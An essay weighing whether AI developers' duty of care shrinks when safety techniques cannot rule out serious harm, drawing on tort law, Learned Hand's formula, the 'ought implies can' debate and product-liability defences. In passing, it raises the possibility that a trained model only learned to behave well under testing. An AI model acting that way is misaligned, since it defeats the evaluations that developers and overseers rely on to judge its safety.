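# Do limited safety techniques reduce what AI developers owe?

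## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies that build the most capable AI systems use safety techniques, which are methods for making a system less likely to cause harm or for finding out beforehand whether it will. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it for dangerous abilities, place filters between it and its users, and monitor what people do with it. None of these techniques yet works reliably enough to rule out serious harm from a powerful system. Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after a developer has used every available technique.

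Suppose a developer has done exactly that and the residual risk is still serious. Has it done what it owes to the people it might hurt? The developer may reply that it did everything possible. That could mean that it had no duty to do more, that it had a duty and kept it, or that it broke the duty but deserves no blame. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### Duty, breach, excuse and liability

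A duty of care is a moral or legal obligation to take care that one's conduct does not harm certain others. In the United States, tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already places this duty on everyone, towards anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). AI developers therefore have it without any special statute. The standard of care is how much care the duty demands, usually what a reasonable person in that position would take, and a breach is conduct that falls below it. An excuse is a reason not to blame someone who committed a breach. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Strict Liability in Private Law*, defines liability as exposure to another person's power to burden you, for example with a new duty.

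Each of these can be present without the next. Suppose a man keeps a large dog in his front garden, and the ordinary law of negligence governs him. He has a duty to passers-by from the day the dog arrives. If he keeps the fence sound and the gate latched, and the dog bites a boy who climbs over, he probably hasn't breached that duty. If he leaves the gate open all afternoon and nobody walks past, he has breached it, possibly without any excuse, but he isn't liable, because nobody was hurt. If he forgets the latch on the day of his wife's funeral and the dog bites the postman, few people would blame him much. A court would probably still make him pay, because it would compare his conduct with a reasonable owner's, not with what he could manage that day.

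Someone can also be liable without a breach. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbour must compensate you even if he took reasonable precautions. This is called strict liability, and US courts apply it to a short list of activities they class as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite.

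Much of this is unsettled for AI developers, including exactly how judges will define their duty. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them, and courts have only begun to hear the first large group of suits over general-purpose models. It does seem fairly settled that a developer cannot clear itself just by showing that it did as much as its competitors, because US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice (*Catastrophic Liability* 2025).

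### The duty to try and the duty to succeed

A person fulfils a duty to try by making the proper effort, whatever the result, but fulfils a duty to succeed only if the required result occurs. Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, uses this distinction to separate negligence from strict liability. On his account, the duty of care in negligence is a duty to try. Care is irrelevant to whether someone fulfils a strict duty, which is commonly mistaken for a duty to take extreme care. A driver under a strict duty not to injure you fulfils it if you escape unhurt, even if he drove home drunk and missed you only because you happened not to step off the pavement. He breaches it if he injures you, even if he took every precaution anyone could think of.

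The tort of negligence combines the two. It means injuring someone through lack of care, so a developer can avoid it either by taking enough care or by injuring nobody. A careless developer whose system happens to do no damage has not committed this tort, though the developer may still have done something wrong.

Gardner describes two ways of understanding that wrong, and they differ on whether a careful developer with no more safety techniques to use can still wrong someone. On the more popular reading, the wrong is the carelessness, and the law requires an injury mostly for practical reasons, such as deciding who may sue. A developer that took all due care therefore did nothing wrong, however bad the outcome. On the other reading, which Gardner traces to the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, the wrong is the injury itself. The law also requires proof of carelessness because it would be unfair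 to make people pay for outcomes they had no way to guard against. The careful developer then owes no compensation but has still wronged the injured person.

Some lawyers object to calling the duty of care a duty to try. The legal standard is impersonal, so some people will fall short of it however hard they try. Gardner replies that these people have a duty to try harder than they can, which is awkward but still a duty to try. The lawyers also object that a person who happens to act safely, with no thought for anyone's safety, seems to satisfy the law. Gardner denies this because nobody can take care to avoid something without trying to avoid it. This second dispute makes little difference to a developer that has deliberately applied every technique it knows. The first is central because it allows for a duty that its holder cannot fulfil. *The Wrongdoing that Gets Results* (Gardner, 2004)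 extends the distinction beyond law to reasons for action in general.

Contracts contain both sorts of duty. UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces the relevant text of the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts. Under these rules, a party may have a duty to achieve a specific result or a duty of best efforts, which requires the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Where it is unclear which duty a party took on, one of the factors UNILEX lists is the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result. This suggests that a very uncertain result is evidence of a promise of effort.

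When nobody can guarantee a safe outcome, a developer tends to owe its contracting partners less, but in tort its liability to strangers could become stricter. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, one factor US courts consider when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is how far reasonable care can reduce its risks. If the danger stays high despite everyone's care, that is a reason for strict liability. However, courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they may never add AI development.

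### Three ways in which techniques can be limited

The developer's reply relies on the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people are obligated to do only what they can do. Whether the principle applies depends on how the techniques fall short, and "we have no adequate technique" can describe at least three situations.

In one case, no technique exists. The dog's owner has searched every shop and no muzzle fits the animal. Likewise, a developer's model might have a dangerous tendency that no known training method removes. This is clearly a case of "cannot", because the developer cannot make the model safe, but it may still be able to keep the model away from the public.

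In another case, a technique exists but nobody can verify that it worked. A trainer has put the dog through a course and pronounces it cured, but the only conclusive test would be to let it loose among strangers. Similarly, a developer may train a model out of some harmful behaviour and see good behaviour in every test, but it would see the same results if the model had only learned to behave well under testing. The developer can apply the technique, and it may have worked, but the developer can't be sure. Gardner warns against confusing the capacity to do a thing with the capacity to guarantee doing it, and a developer that pleads inability here would be making that mistake. Its difficulty is that it must decide whether to release the model without knowing how large the risk is.

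In the last situation, a technique exists but costs too much or takes too long. A higher fence would hold the dog, but the owner does not want to pay for it. A developer may say that it cannot test a model for another six months when it means that the delay would lose it the market. People often use "cannot" this way, and sometimes the expense or delay really is out of all proportion to the danger. But the developer could pay or wait, so the argument is about how much expense or delay a duty of care can require.

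### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known legal answer to that question comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the lines holding the *Anna C* and five other barges at a New York pier, and soon afterwards all six broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The owner sued for the loss, and the court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was a failure of care.

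Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). He made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting the precaution if

B < P × L

P and L change with circumstances. A storm raises the probability, and so does a crowded harbour where tugs constantly move barges. B includes more than money, since the bargee had to go ashore at times and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had some excuse for being away. The bargee had invented a story to explain his absence, which the judges took as evidence that he had no excuse. The owner bore a third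 of the loss from the sinking.

Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the part of the expected loss it removes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an imaginary AI developer facing a possible catastrophe of $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%; an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%; a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and removes $800 million of expected loss, so the move is obligatory under Hand's test.

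Ramakrishnan also gives this developer total assets of $5 billion. The company can lose no more than that, so by its own calculation the same step reduces its expected loss by only $20 million. If it had to pay for any catastrophe regardless of its precautions, self-interest would lead it to stop at the basic programme. In Hand's formula, however, L is the whole loss, including the part the developer could not pay.

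Weil writes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a person injured by an AI system must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that under current US law, the decision not to build or deploy the system does not count as one. Ramakrishnan treats careless open release, and giving a highly dangerous model to the wrong people, as conduct that negligence law can cover. Restricting access may therefore count as a legal precaution even though abstaining from development or deployment would not. There is no obvious reason to exclude abstention when judging what developers owe morally.

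### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer has a new model ready. If it releases the model to the public with no safety techniques, there is a 2% chance each year that an accident or misuse will cause a $10 billion loss. Using all known techniques lowers the chance to 0.5%. If the developer also restricts access, say to vetted customers, the chance falls to 0.05%. For this example, the tolerable level is assumed to be 0.1%.

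| | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one such loss in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release, no techniques | 2% | $200 million | about 18% |
| Public release, all known techniques | 0.5% | $50 million | about 5% |
| Restricted release, all known techniques | 0.05% | $5 million | about 0.5% |
| Tolerable level | 0.1% | $10 million | about 1% |

The techniques remove $150 million of expected loss a year, so Hand's formula requires them as a package if they cost less than that. Restricting access removes another $45 million. Its cost includes the developer's lost revenue and the benefits lost to excluded users and to people who would have gained from their work. The formula requires restriction if this cost totals $30 million a year, but not if it totals $60 million, even though a public release would then run at five times the tolerable level.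 The 0.1% limit is therefore an assumption separate from the formula. It stands for whatever limit a regulator or a sound moral judgement would set, and someone who thinks that costs and benefits settle everything will not accept it.

The figures are also more precise than any real developer's would be. If nobody can verify that the techniques worked, the developer would not know whether the figure for its public release was 0.5% or still close to 2%.

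Given these numbers, the developer cannot make a public release tolerably safe, but it can keep the risk below 0.1% by restricting access. Developers sometimes take such steps. Ramakrishnan mentions, for example, that Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model in 2026 because of its hacking abilities.

There are three main views of what the developer owes. The first is that the duty shrinks to what the developer's techniques can achieve, so a public release at 0.5% does not breach it if the developer has applied them all. The second is that the duty changes, so a developer that cannot make the public release safe enough must instead warn people, restrict access or withhold the system. The third is that the duty stands in full, so a public release at 0.5% wrongs the people it endangers even if nobody could have made it safer.

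## What "ought implies can" says and how well it holds

The view that a developer's duty shrinks to what its techniques can achieve depends on the principle that "ought implies can". People who want to be free of a duty usually invoke the principle's logically equivalent contrapositive, that if a person cannot do something, it is false that they ought to do it. A developer that cannot make its model safe would argue that it therefore has no duty to do so.

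Even if that argument works, it removes only one duty. A man who cannot swim has no duty to swim after a drowning child, but he still may not take a child out in a leaky boat.

Bassford's *Ought Implies Can or Could Have* traces the principle to Kant, possibly to Aquinas, and perhaps as far back as the Roman law maxim *ad impossibilia nemo tenetur*, or "no one is bound to the impossible". Philosophers often name the principle after Kant, but they dispute what he meant by it, and Robert Stern argued in 2004 that recent philosophers use it in ways that Kant did not. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he knows that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Kant reasons here from the duty to the ability, while a developer who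 cites limited safety techniques reasons from the inability to the absence of a duty. The two inferences are logically equivalent, but someone who is surer of the duty than of the inability will be suspicious of anyone who says "I can't".

### What counts as being able

The philosopher Peter Vranas (2007) defends the principle at length in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. He holds that a person has an obligation to do something at a given time only if, at that time, they have both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation where one can use them. For example, a good chess player has no opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. The obligations are objective, so they depend on the facts and not on what the person has reason to believe. They are also *pro tanto*, which means that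 some reason supports them but stronger reasons may outweigh it.

Vranas uses "can" in a broad sense. A woman who can't bring herself to put her arm into a cesspool to get her wallet back is still able to do it in this sense, and so is a person who would die in the attempt. Expense and delay therefore don't amount to inability. Vranas similarly argues that addictive impulses are very hard to resist but not irresistible, since smokers manage not to smoke on aeroplanes and kleptomaniacs generally avoid stealing in front of a police officer.

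Ability does not require likely success either. Vranas allows that a chess player can beat an opponent who usually beats her. But she does need to know how to play. *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (Vranas 2018) gives the example of a person who has forgotten the ten-digit combination of a safe. He can dial any ten digits and might hit on the right ones by luck, but he cannot open the safe without forcing it because he doesn't know how.

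A developer with no technique for removing a dangerous tendency is like the owner of the safe. Some setting of the model's internal numbers might make it harmless, but nobody knows how to find that setting. A developer with a technique that often works but nobody can check is more like the chess player.

Bassford instead judges what a person can do by the resources that person has, including money, technology and institutions, so a poor developer might lack an ability that a rich one has. He leaves open whether his version of the principle applies to institutions. Onora O'Neill, however, holds that institutions, like individuals, have obligations only where they have adequate capabilities to fulfil them (quoted in Buckwalter, *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*).

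### Why people believe it

Some cases make the principle seem plainly right. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) reproduces one from the philosopher David Copp. A man is drowning, and a woman named Aurelia might swim out to him, but sharks would attack her and stop her from reaching him. Copp thinks her inability to rescue him is enough to show that morality does not require her to, and the principle would explain why.

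R. M. Hare gave another argument, based on what deciding is like. Suppose a gale is driving your boat onto the French shore and you have no control over where you land. You can wonder whether you will land in France, but you can't deliberate about whether to land there. Hare concluded that you also can't sensibly ask whether you ought to.

Vranas tries to derive the principle from premises about reasons:

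1. If a person has an obligation to do something, the person has a reason to do it.
2. If a person has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of that person.
3. If doing something is a potential action of a person, the person can do it.

It follows that people can do whatever they have an obligation to do. The link between obligations and reasons is fairly uncontroversial, because it would be very strange to have a moral obligation without a moral reason. The link between potential actions and ability holds by definition, since Vranas uses "potential action" to mean something the person has the ability and opportunity to do. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people have reasons only for actions they can perform.

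Vranas supports that claim by arguing that reasons for belief are reasons for things one could believe, so reasons for action should likewise be reasons for things one could do. He also argues that if we had a reason to do whatever it would be good to do, a mother would have a reason to run faster than light to snatch her baby from the path of a train, and the target of a nuclear missile would have a reason to make it vanish by waving at it. He takes these results to be clearly false.

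The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that Aurelia has a reason to save the man and that the sharks merely prevent her from acting on it. Vranas admits that his premise may be more controversial than the principle he uses it to prove. Still, a critic of the argument has to deny that reasons for action exist to guide choices among things a person can do.

### The student who went to the cinema

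Vranas opens with a case that seems to go against his view. A student promised to hand in a paper by 9 am but went to the cinema the night before and wrote nothing. At 8:57 the student asks the professor what to do, and the professor says the student should hand in a paper by 9. The student objects that this is impossible and that "ought" implies "can". The professor thinks this would make a mockery of morality, because people could escape any unwanted duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. The student thinks it also makes a mockery of morality to demand something that nobody could do in three minutes.

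The student caused this inability, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use "ought implies can" as a defence. Vranas agrees with the student that the obligation to hand in a paper by 9 ended when it became impossible to write one, but new obligations usually replace an obligation that ends this way.

Vranas argues for this with another example. You have promised to return a rare book to a friend by 9 am, but you have left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would make your friend just as happy. You clearly ought to buy it and hand it over by 9. You do not have to hand over both books, so the obligation to return the original must have ended before the deadline. An opponent could answer that you only ever owed your friend a copy of the book, but if you promised the original, Vranas seems to be right.

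His other argument is less convincing. Everyone agrees that by 9:01 the student no longer has an obligation to hand in a paper by 9. Vranas asks why the obligation should still have existed at 8:59, when the student could have met the deadline only by typing at superhuman speed. An opponent can answer that the obligation lasted until the deadline because that was when the student broke it.

Vranas argues that the student still deserves to fail the course. He compares the student to a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 am and at 8:30 boards a plane to Seattle. Once he is in the air, the man has no obligation to be at the wedding. But until he boarded, he had an obligation to be there, and so an obligation not to do anything that would make him miss it. He knowingly broke this second obligation by boarding. He is to blame for that and for its bad consequences, including the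 woman's humiliation, and he owes her at least an apology.

So even a strict believer in "ought implies can" does not have to accept inability as a complete defence. If AI developers helped cause their own inability to make a model safe, they could lose the duty to make it safe and still be to blame for what they did earlier.

Duties that come with a role pose a different difficulty for the principle. The philosopher Richard Feldman observed that teachers ought to explain things clearly and parents ought to look after their children, even though an incompetent teacher or an incapable parent may be unable to. Unlike the student, who could have written the paper the night before, the teacher may never have been able to explain things clearly and may not be at fault for that, yet it still seems natural to say that the teacher ought to.

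### "Can or could have"

Bassford thinks philosophers should keep the principle but weaken it. On his version, a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it or could have done it when the duty began. In his example, Savanna promises at 1:00 to meet her friend Emma for dinner at 6:00. She then goes to a film that ends at 5:30, and the restaurant is an hour's drive away. At 5:30 she can no longer get there in time, but at 1:00 she could have, so the duty remains, and the same is true of the student.

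It is also true of Ron, who has to repay a bank loan by noon and loses all the money to a mugger at 11:45. Ron still has the duty to pay at noon. He probably doesn't deserve blame for failing, but Bassford's principle concerns only whether there is a duty and has no bearing on blame. This seems to me the more natural description of Ron's position, though

 Vranas can reply that Ron merely acquires a new duty to pay as soon as possible.

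Bassford mainly objects that the stricter principle makes duties disappear for no proper reason. An all-things-considered duty normally ends because a more urgent duty overrides it or because the person it is owed to waives it. But Emma has not released Savanna from her duty, and nothing more important has come up.

"Could have" doesn't help with people who never had the ability. Bassford considers Margo, who deliberately leaves her wallet at home to get a $5 coffee without paying. The barista makes her drink, but she has no money and could not have paid at any time since she ordered. Bassford concludes that she has only a *prima facie* duty to pay, meaning one that does not bind her all things considered, though he adds that breaking such a duty can still be a serious wrong. This result is uncomfortable because Margo clearly seems to owe the $5. Bradley makes a similar objection about role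 duties. Under Bassford's principle, a teacher who never could explain things clearly would have no obligation to do so.

A developer that never had a way to make its model safe is in Margo's position, not Savanna's. Under a "could have" version of the principle, it would still have a duty to make the model safe only if it once had a way to do so, perhaps by building a different kind of model.

### Three senses of "ought"

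Bradley suggests that the professor and the student may both be right because the meaning of "ought" depends on the conversation, as the meaning of "tall" does. Michael Jordan is tall for a man but not for a basketball player. Similarly, saying that someone ought to do something means that they do it in the best of the possibilities under consideration, and the purpose of the conversation helps determine which possibilities those are.

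People use the ideal "ought" to describe how things should be, regardless of anybody's limits, so it does not imply "can". They use the deliberative "ought" to decide what to do or to advise someone else. It implies "can" because they consider only what the person is able to do. They use the blaming "ought" to hold someone responsible, and it implies "can" unless the person is to blame for the inability. Bradley bases that exception on the idea that people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their actions. A student who spent the night at the cinema, for example, could foresee that this would leave no time to write and therefore no paper.

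The table applies these three senses to the student, to Aurelia, and to two people who are not at fault: a student who spent the past month in a coma and a teacher who must teach a subject nobody taught him.

| Ought this person to do it? | Ideal | Deliberative | Blaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who went to the cinema | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student who was in a coma | Yes | No | No |
| Aurelia, kept back by sharks | Yes | No | No |
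| Teacher who never learned the subject | Yes | No | No |

One objection is that this treats the argument between the professor and the student as a misunderstanding, when it looks like a real disagreement. Bradley replies, among other things, that they may be disagreeing about which sense to use, and that the choice matters a great deal to someone facing punishment. Once they agree that they are talking about blame, the student can't insist on considering only what was possible at 8:57.

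If Bradley is right, a developer that cites "ought implies can" to settle what it owes must say which question it is answering. The principle holds when the developer is deciding what to do next, but it must then consider everything it is able to do, including withholding the model. People deciding whether to blame the developer for an injury can ask how it became unable to prevent one. People who say that AI models ought to be safe may just be describing how things should be.

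### What ordinary people judge

Philosophers often defend the principle by saying that everyone accepts it. Several research groups have tested this claim, and Buckwalter, who took part in some of the work, reviews the results.

In one experiment by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri (2015), participants read about Michael, who is alone in a park when a small girl falls into a pond and will drown unless someone quickly pulls her out. About half the participants read that Michael could swim fast enough to save her. The rest read that he couldn't because his legs were suddenly paralysed. Participants then chose one of four descriptions, which combined "morally obligated" or "not morally obligated" with "physically able" or "not physically able". When Michael could swim, 83% chose "obligated and able". When he was paralysed, 78% chose "obligated but not able".

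Participants blamed Michael much less for the girl's death when he was paralysed. They denied that he deserved blame in that case, and they were divided when he could have saved her.

The participants might have meant only that Michael had the obligation until his legs failed, which would be consistent with "ought implies can". Buckwalter and Turri therefore ran versions in which he had been paralysed since birth, or in which no human could have saved the victim. Most participants still said he had an obligation.

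Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2016) tested how people judge someone who makes himself unable to do what he promised. In their story, Brown promises to meet a friend at the cinema for a 6:00 film, and the cinema admits nobody after the start. The drive takes fifteen minutes. In one version, Brown leaves at 5:45 and his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to see the film and deliberately waits until it is too late. Participants rated whether, at 5:50, he could get there by 6:00, whether he ought to, and whether he was to blame for not making it.

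In both versions, participants strongly disagreed that he could get there. They tended to agree that he ought to if he had delayed on purpose, and to disagree if his car had broken down. Their "ought" ratings correlated with their blame ratings but not with their "can" ratings, and the researchers concluded that the ordinary concept of "ought" does not entail "can".

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Brown was unable to get there in both versions and the participants knew it, so their "can" ratings had little room to vary and couldn't correlate strongly with anything. The effect of fault is more informative. Bradley would expect it of the blaming "ought", which still applies to someone who is unable to act only if that person is to blame for the inability. The answers about Michael don't fit that sense, because people thought he had an obligation but did not blame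 him. They fit the ideal "ought" better.

In *Does Ought Imply Can?*, Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa (2017) argued that problems in the design of Buckwalter and Turri's studies had affected participants' answers. Using a different design in their own studies, they found that people did treat obligation as depending on ability.

Philosophers also disagree about what such judgements could prove. Buckwalter argues that the main case for the principle is that it belongs to common sense, so evidence that common sense rejects it removes much of its support. He limits this conclusion to English speakers and calls for work in other cultures. Vranas gave two reasons for caution before these experiments took place. First, people can fail to notice what their own concepts entail, so "I ought to, but I can't" may sound coherent even if it isn't. Second, people often say "ought" without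 ascribing an obligation to anyone, as in "everyone ought to be happy". The woman in Boston might naturally say "But you ought to be here!" at 9:01, when nobody thinks the man still has an obligation to arrive by 9.

That second point is weaker against the experiment with Michael, because its participants chose the words "morally obligated". The experiments make it hard to claim that the principle is obvious to everyone, but they don't refute Vranas's argument from reasons, which could be sound even if most people had never thought of it.

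### A duty with an "if" in it

Unlike the duty to hand in a paper, a developer's duty is conditional. If the developer releases a model, it must make the model safe. Vranas notes that the usual versions of "ought implies can" don't cover conditional duties, and he proposes one that does. On his version, a person has a duty only while able to obey it, and obeying it means making sure not to violate it.

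His example is a duty to vaccinate someone tomorrow if you synthesise a vaccine today. You may be unable to vaccinate anyone tomorrow, but you violate the duty only if you synthesise the vaccine and then fail to vaccinate, and you can avoid that combination.

It matters that you control the condition. Vranas also describes Paula, a very poor woman who promises to buy her son a château if she wins a thousand dollars in the lottery, which wouldn't cover even the down payment. Suppose she already holds a ticket and can't influence the draw. If she wins, she will violate the duty whatever she does, so she can't make sure of obeying it, and Vranas thinks she doesn't have it. A developer is in a position like the vaccine maker's, because it decides whether to release. As long as not releasing is a real option, the developer can obey the duty, so "ought implies can" does not excuse it from the duty.

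One can also derive a duty not to release. Let R mean that the developer releases the model publicly and S mean that the model is safe enough for that release. "R → S" means "if R, then S", which is false only when R is true and S is false. "O" means "it ought to be the case that".

The derivation uses assumptions from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. It assumes that the courses of action open to the developer can be ranked from best to worst, that at least one is best, and that something ought to be the case if it is true in all of the best ones. This gives a rule usually called closure: if p ought to be the case, and q is true in every open course in which p is true, then q ought to be the case too. Standard deontic logic applies closure only where q follows from p by logic alone, but here closure also has to cover what follows from the limits of the developer's techniques.

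1. O(R → S). The developer ought not to release the model without making it safe.
2. In every open course in which R is true, S is false. The developer cannot combine release with safety.
3. So in every open course in which R → S is true, R is false. If R were true, S would have to be both true and false.
4. So O(not R), by closure. The developer ought not to release the model.

If "safe enough" means within the tolerable level in the earlier invented example, then no public release is safe enough, but a restricted release is, so the duty in step 4 allows it. The developer only has to refrain from releasing the model to the public.

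A critic could reject closure. Vranas does so for obligations. He holds that you may have an obligation to help someone without having an obligation to help or kill him, although helping him entails that you help or kill him. He does accept that whatever is necessary for fulfilling an obligation is in some sense obligatory. Rejecting closure wouldn't help the developer much, because even without a separate duty not to release, an unsafe release would still violate the original duty in step 1.

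A different reading of the condition would help the developer more. On that reading, the developer has no duty about safety until it releases the model, and only then acquires a duty to make it safe. By that time it can't, so under "ought implies can" the duty never arises, and the developer has violated nothing. But Margo could say the same about her coffee. She had no duty to pay until she ordered, and by then she couldn't pay. If it was still wrong of her to order, the better reading is that she had a duty not to order without paying, which she could have obeyed by staying at home.

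The developer may also dispute the claim that release and safety cannot be combined, because a model might be safe even when nobody can verify whether a technique worked. But a duty of care plausibly also requires good evidence of safety, and the derivation still works if S means that the developer has such evidence. A developer that can't get the evidence would then have a duty not to release, even if the model would have been harmless.

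Someone who accepts all of this can still say that other considerations sometimes outweigh the duty. If the duty in step 1 is only *pro tanto*, so is the duty not to release, and the many lives a model would save might justify releasing it even if it is not safe enough by the usual standard. An unsafe release would then rank among the best courses open to the developer, and step 1 would be false as a claim about what the developer ought to do all things considered.

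Finally, a critic can replace "safe" in step 1 with "as safe as known techniques can make it". A developer can meet that standard and still release a model, so no duty to withhold the model follows. Limited techniques would reduce the duty only if it were changed in this way, but "ought implies can" does not require the change, because the developer could already meet the stricter duty by not releasing. Anyone who prefers the weaker duty needs a different argument for it.

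## The view that the duty shrinks to what can be done

People who defend the weaker duty hold that a developer owes it to the people it might hurt to apply the best available safety techniques properly. If it does so and someone is still hurt, they consider the injury a misfortune, like a death in surgery when the surgeon made no mistake.

On this view, the developer needs no excuse, because it kept its duty. This does not hold if it left out a known technique merely to save money or reach the market sooner.

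### Capacity, hindsight and lost benefits

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument about capacity in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961). He defended the punishment of careless people against lawyers who thought it unjust to punish someone for a danger he hadn't thought of. In one example, a workman mending a roof in a busy town throws materials into the street without looking. The workman didn't think about the people below, but he could have, and Hart thinks that is enough to make blame fair.

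Hart thought it was fair to punish someone for negligence only if two conditions were met. The person must have failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and he must have been able to take them, given his own mental and physical capacities. Civil courts mostly ignore the second condition, but many people find it convincing as an account of moral blame.

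A developer that has used every known technique could not have made its model safer, and neither could anyone else. But it escapes blame under Hart's condition only if withholding the model is not a precaution that a reasonable developer would take. Hart's questions are about precautions, and a workman who can't see the street from the roof can still carry the materials down a ladder. Similarly, a developer that can't make its model safe can withhold it.

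The view's supporters also argue that it is unfair to judge people by what was learned only later. After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A developer that released a model in 2023 could not have used a test invented in 2026. This is a good reason to judge developers by what they could have known at the time, but it doesn't excuse them for ignoring what they did know, which may include that their techniques were unreliable.

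The remaining argument is that imperfect products can have large benefits. If nobody could release them, people would have no cars and few medicines, and courts already accept that some valuable drugs cannot be made safe. People may also die because a developer withheld an AI model that would have saved them, although nobody will ever be able to identify them. These benefits are the best reason to think that a reasonable developer would sometimes release a model despite a serious residual risk.

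However, the argument justifies a release only when the benefits are large enough. Suppose a model is useful only for writing birthday verses but has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon. It would not be worth releasing even if its developer had used the best available techniques. Anyone who defends a release by its benefits has to compare them with the risk, much as Learned Hand did, and will sometimes find that the developer should have held the model back.

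### The state-of-the-art defence

The view has a legal counterpart in the state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody at the time could have known of or prevented the danger. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the defence in one case and largely restored it two years later.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), people with asbestos diseases, and relatives of people who had died of them, sued manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have discovered it when they sold the products. The court rejected this defence to a strict liability claim. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to determine what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. It also thought that liability would encourage safety research, because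 what an industry knows depends partly on how much it spends on research.

In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was a small child. The manufacturer said it had not known of this side effect at the time. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances.

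Under *Feldman*, ignorance alone does not excuse a manufacturer. A manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, and it must prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. If it learns of the danger later, it must warn people then. Most American courts take a similar approach. California's Supreme Court, for example, allowed asbestos manufacturers to present evidence that such information was not available in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991).

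These cases are about dangers that nobody knew of, but AI developers more often know of a danger and lack a way to remove it. A 1987 New Jersey statute is closer to their situation. It generally protects a manufacturer from a design-defect claim if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. But even when no such alternative exists, a court can deny the manufacturer this protection if the product is extremely dangerous, has little or no usefulness, and puts people other than its users at risk of serious injury.

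The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard refers to the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

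The relevant period includes any time the product remained within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and keeps updating it may therefore have to account for discoveries made after release.

As worded, the defence covers only defects that nobody could discover. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in testing and releases the model anyway cannot use the defence for that tendency, even if nobody could have removed it. The developer could still argue that the model was not defective, since a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

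Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line, and they need not all offer the defence. Under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely, while Spain excluded it for food and medicines. States may keep such exclusions and may add new ones for particular categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. If Finland keeps its exclusion, a developer could be liable there for an undiscoverable defect but not be liable for the same defect in a state that allows the defence.

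### A professional standard for AI developers

Some legal scholars would judge AI developers as courts judge doctors and lawyers. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), by the law professor Bryan Choi, starts from the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Under that standard, even an unpaid hobbyist would have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, so not knowing a common technique would be no excuse. But nobody would have to use cutting-edge research, especially if it was not yet well established in practice.

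Choi suggests that a standard of customary care may fit AI better. Under this standard, courts compare a professional's conduct with what members of the profession actually do. Where a profession has several schools of thought, a member can follow a minority school without being negligent. Choi argues that AI practices change too quickly and differ too much between uses for courts to settle on one reasonable way of working. Experts would have to describe the industry's customs in court, which would make those customs more public. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

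The customary standard could require less than the best available safety techniques. If a technique works but few developers use it, a developer could leave it out and still meet the standard.

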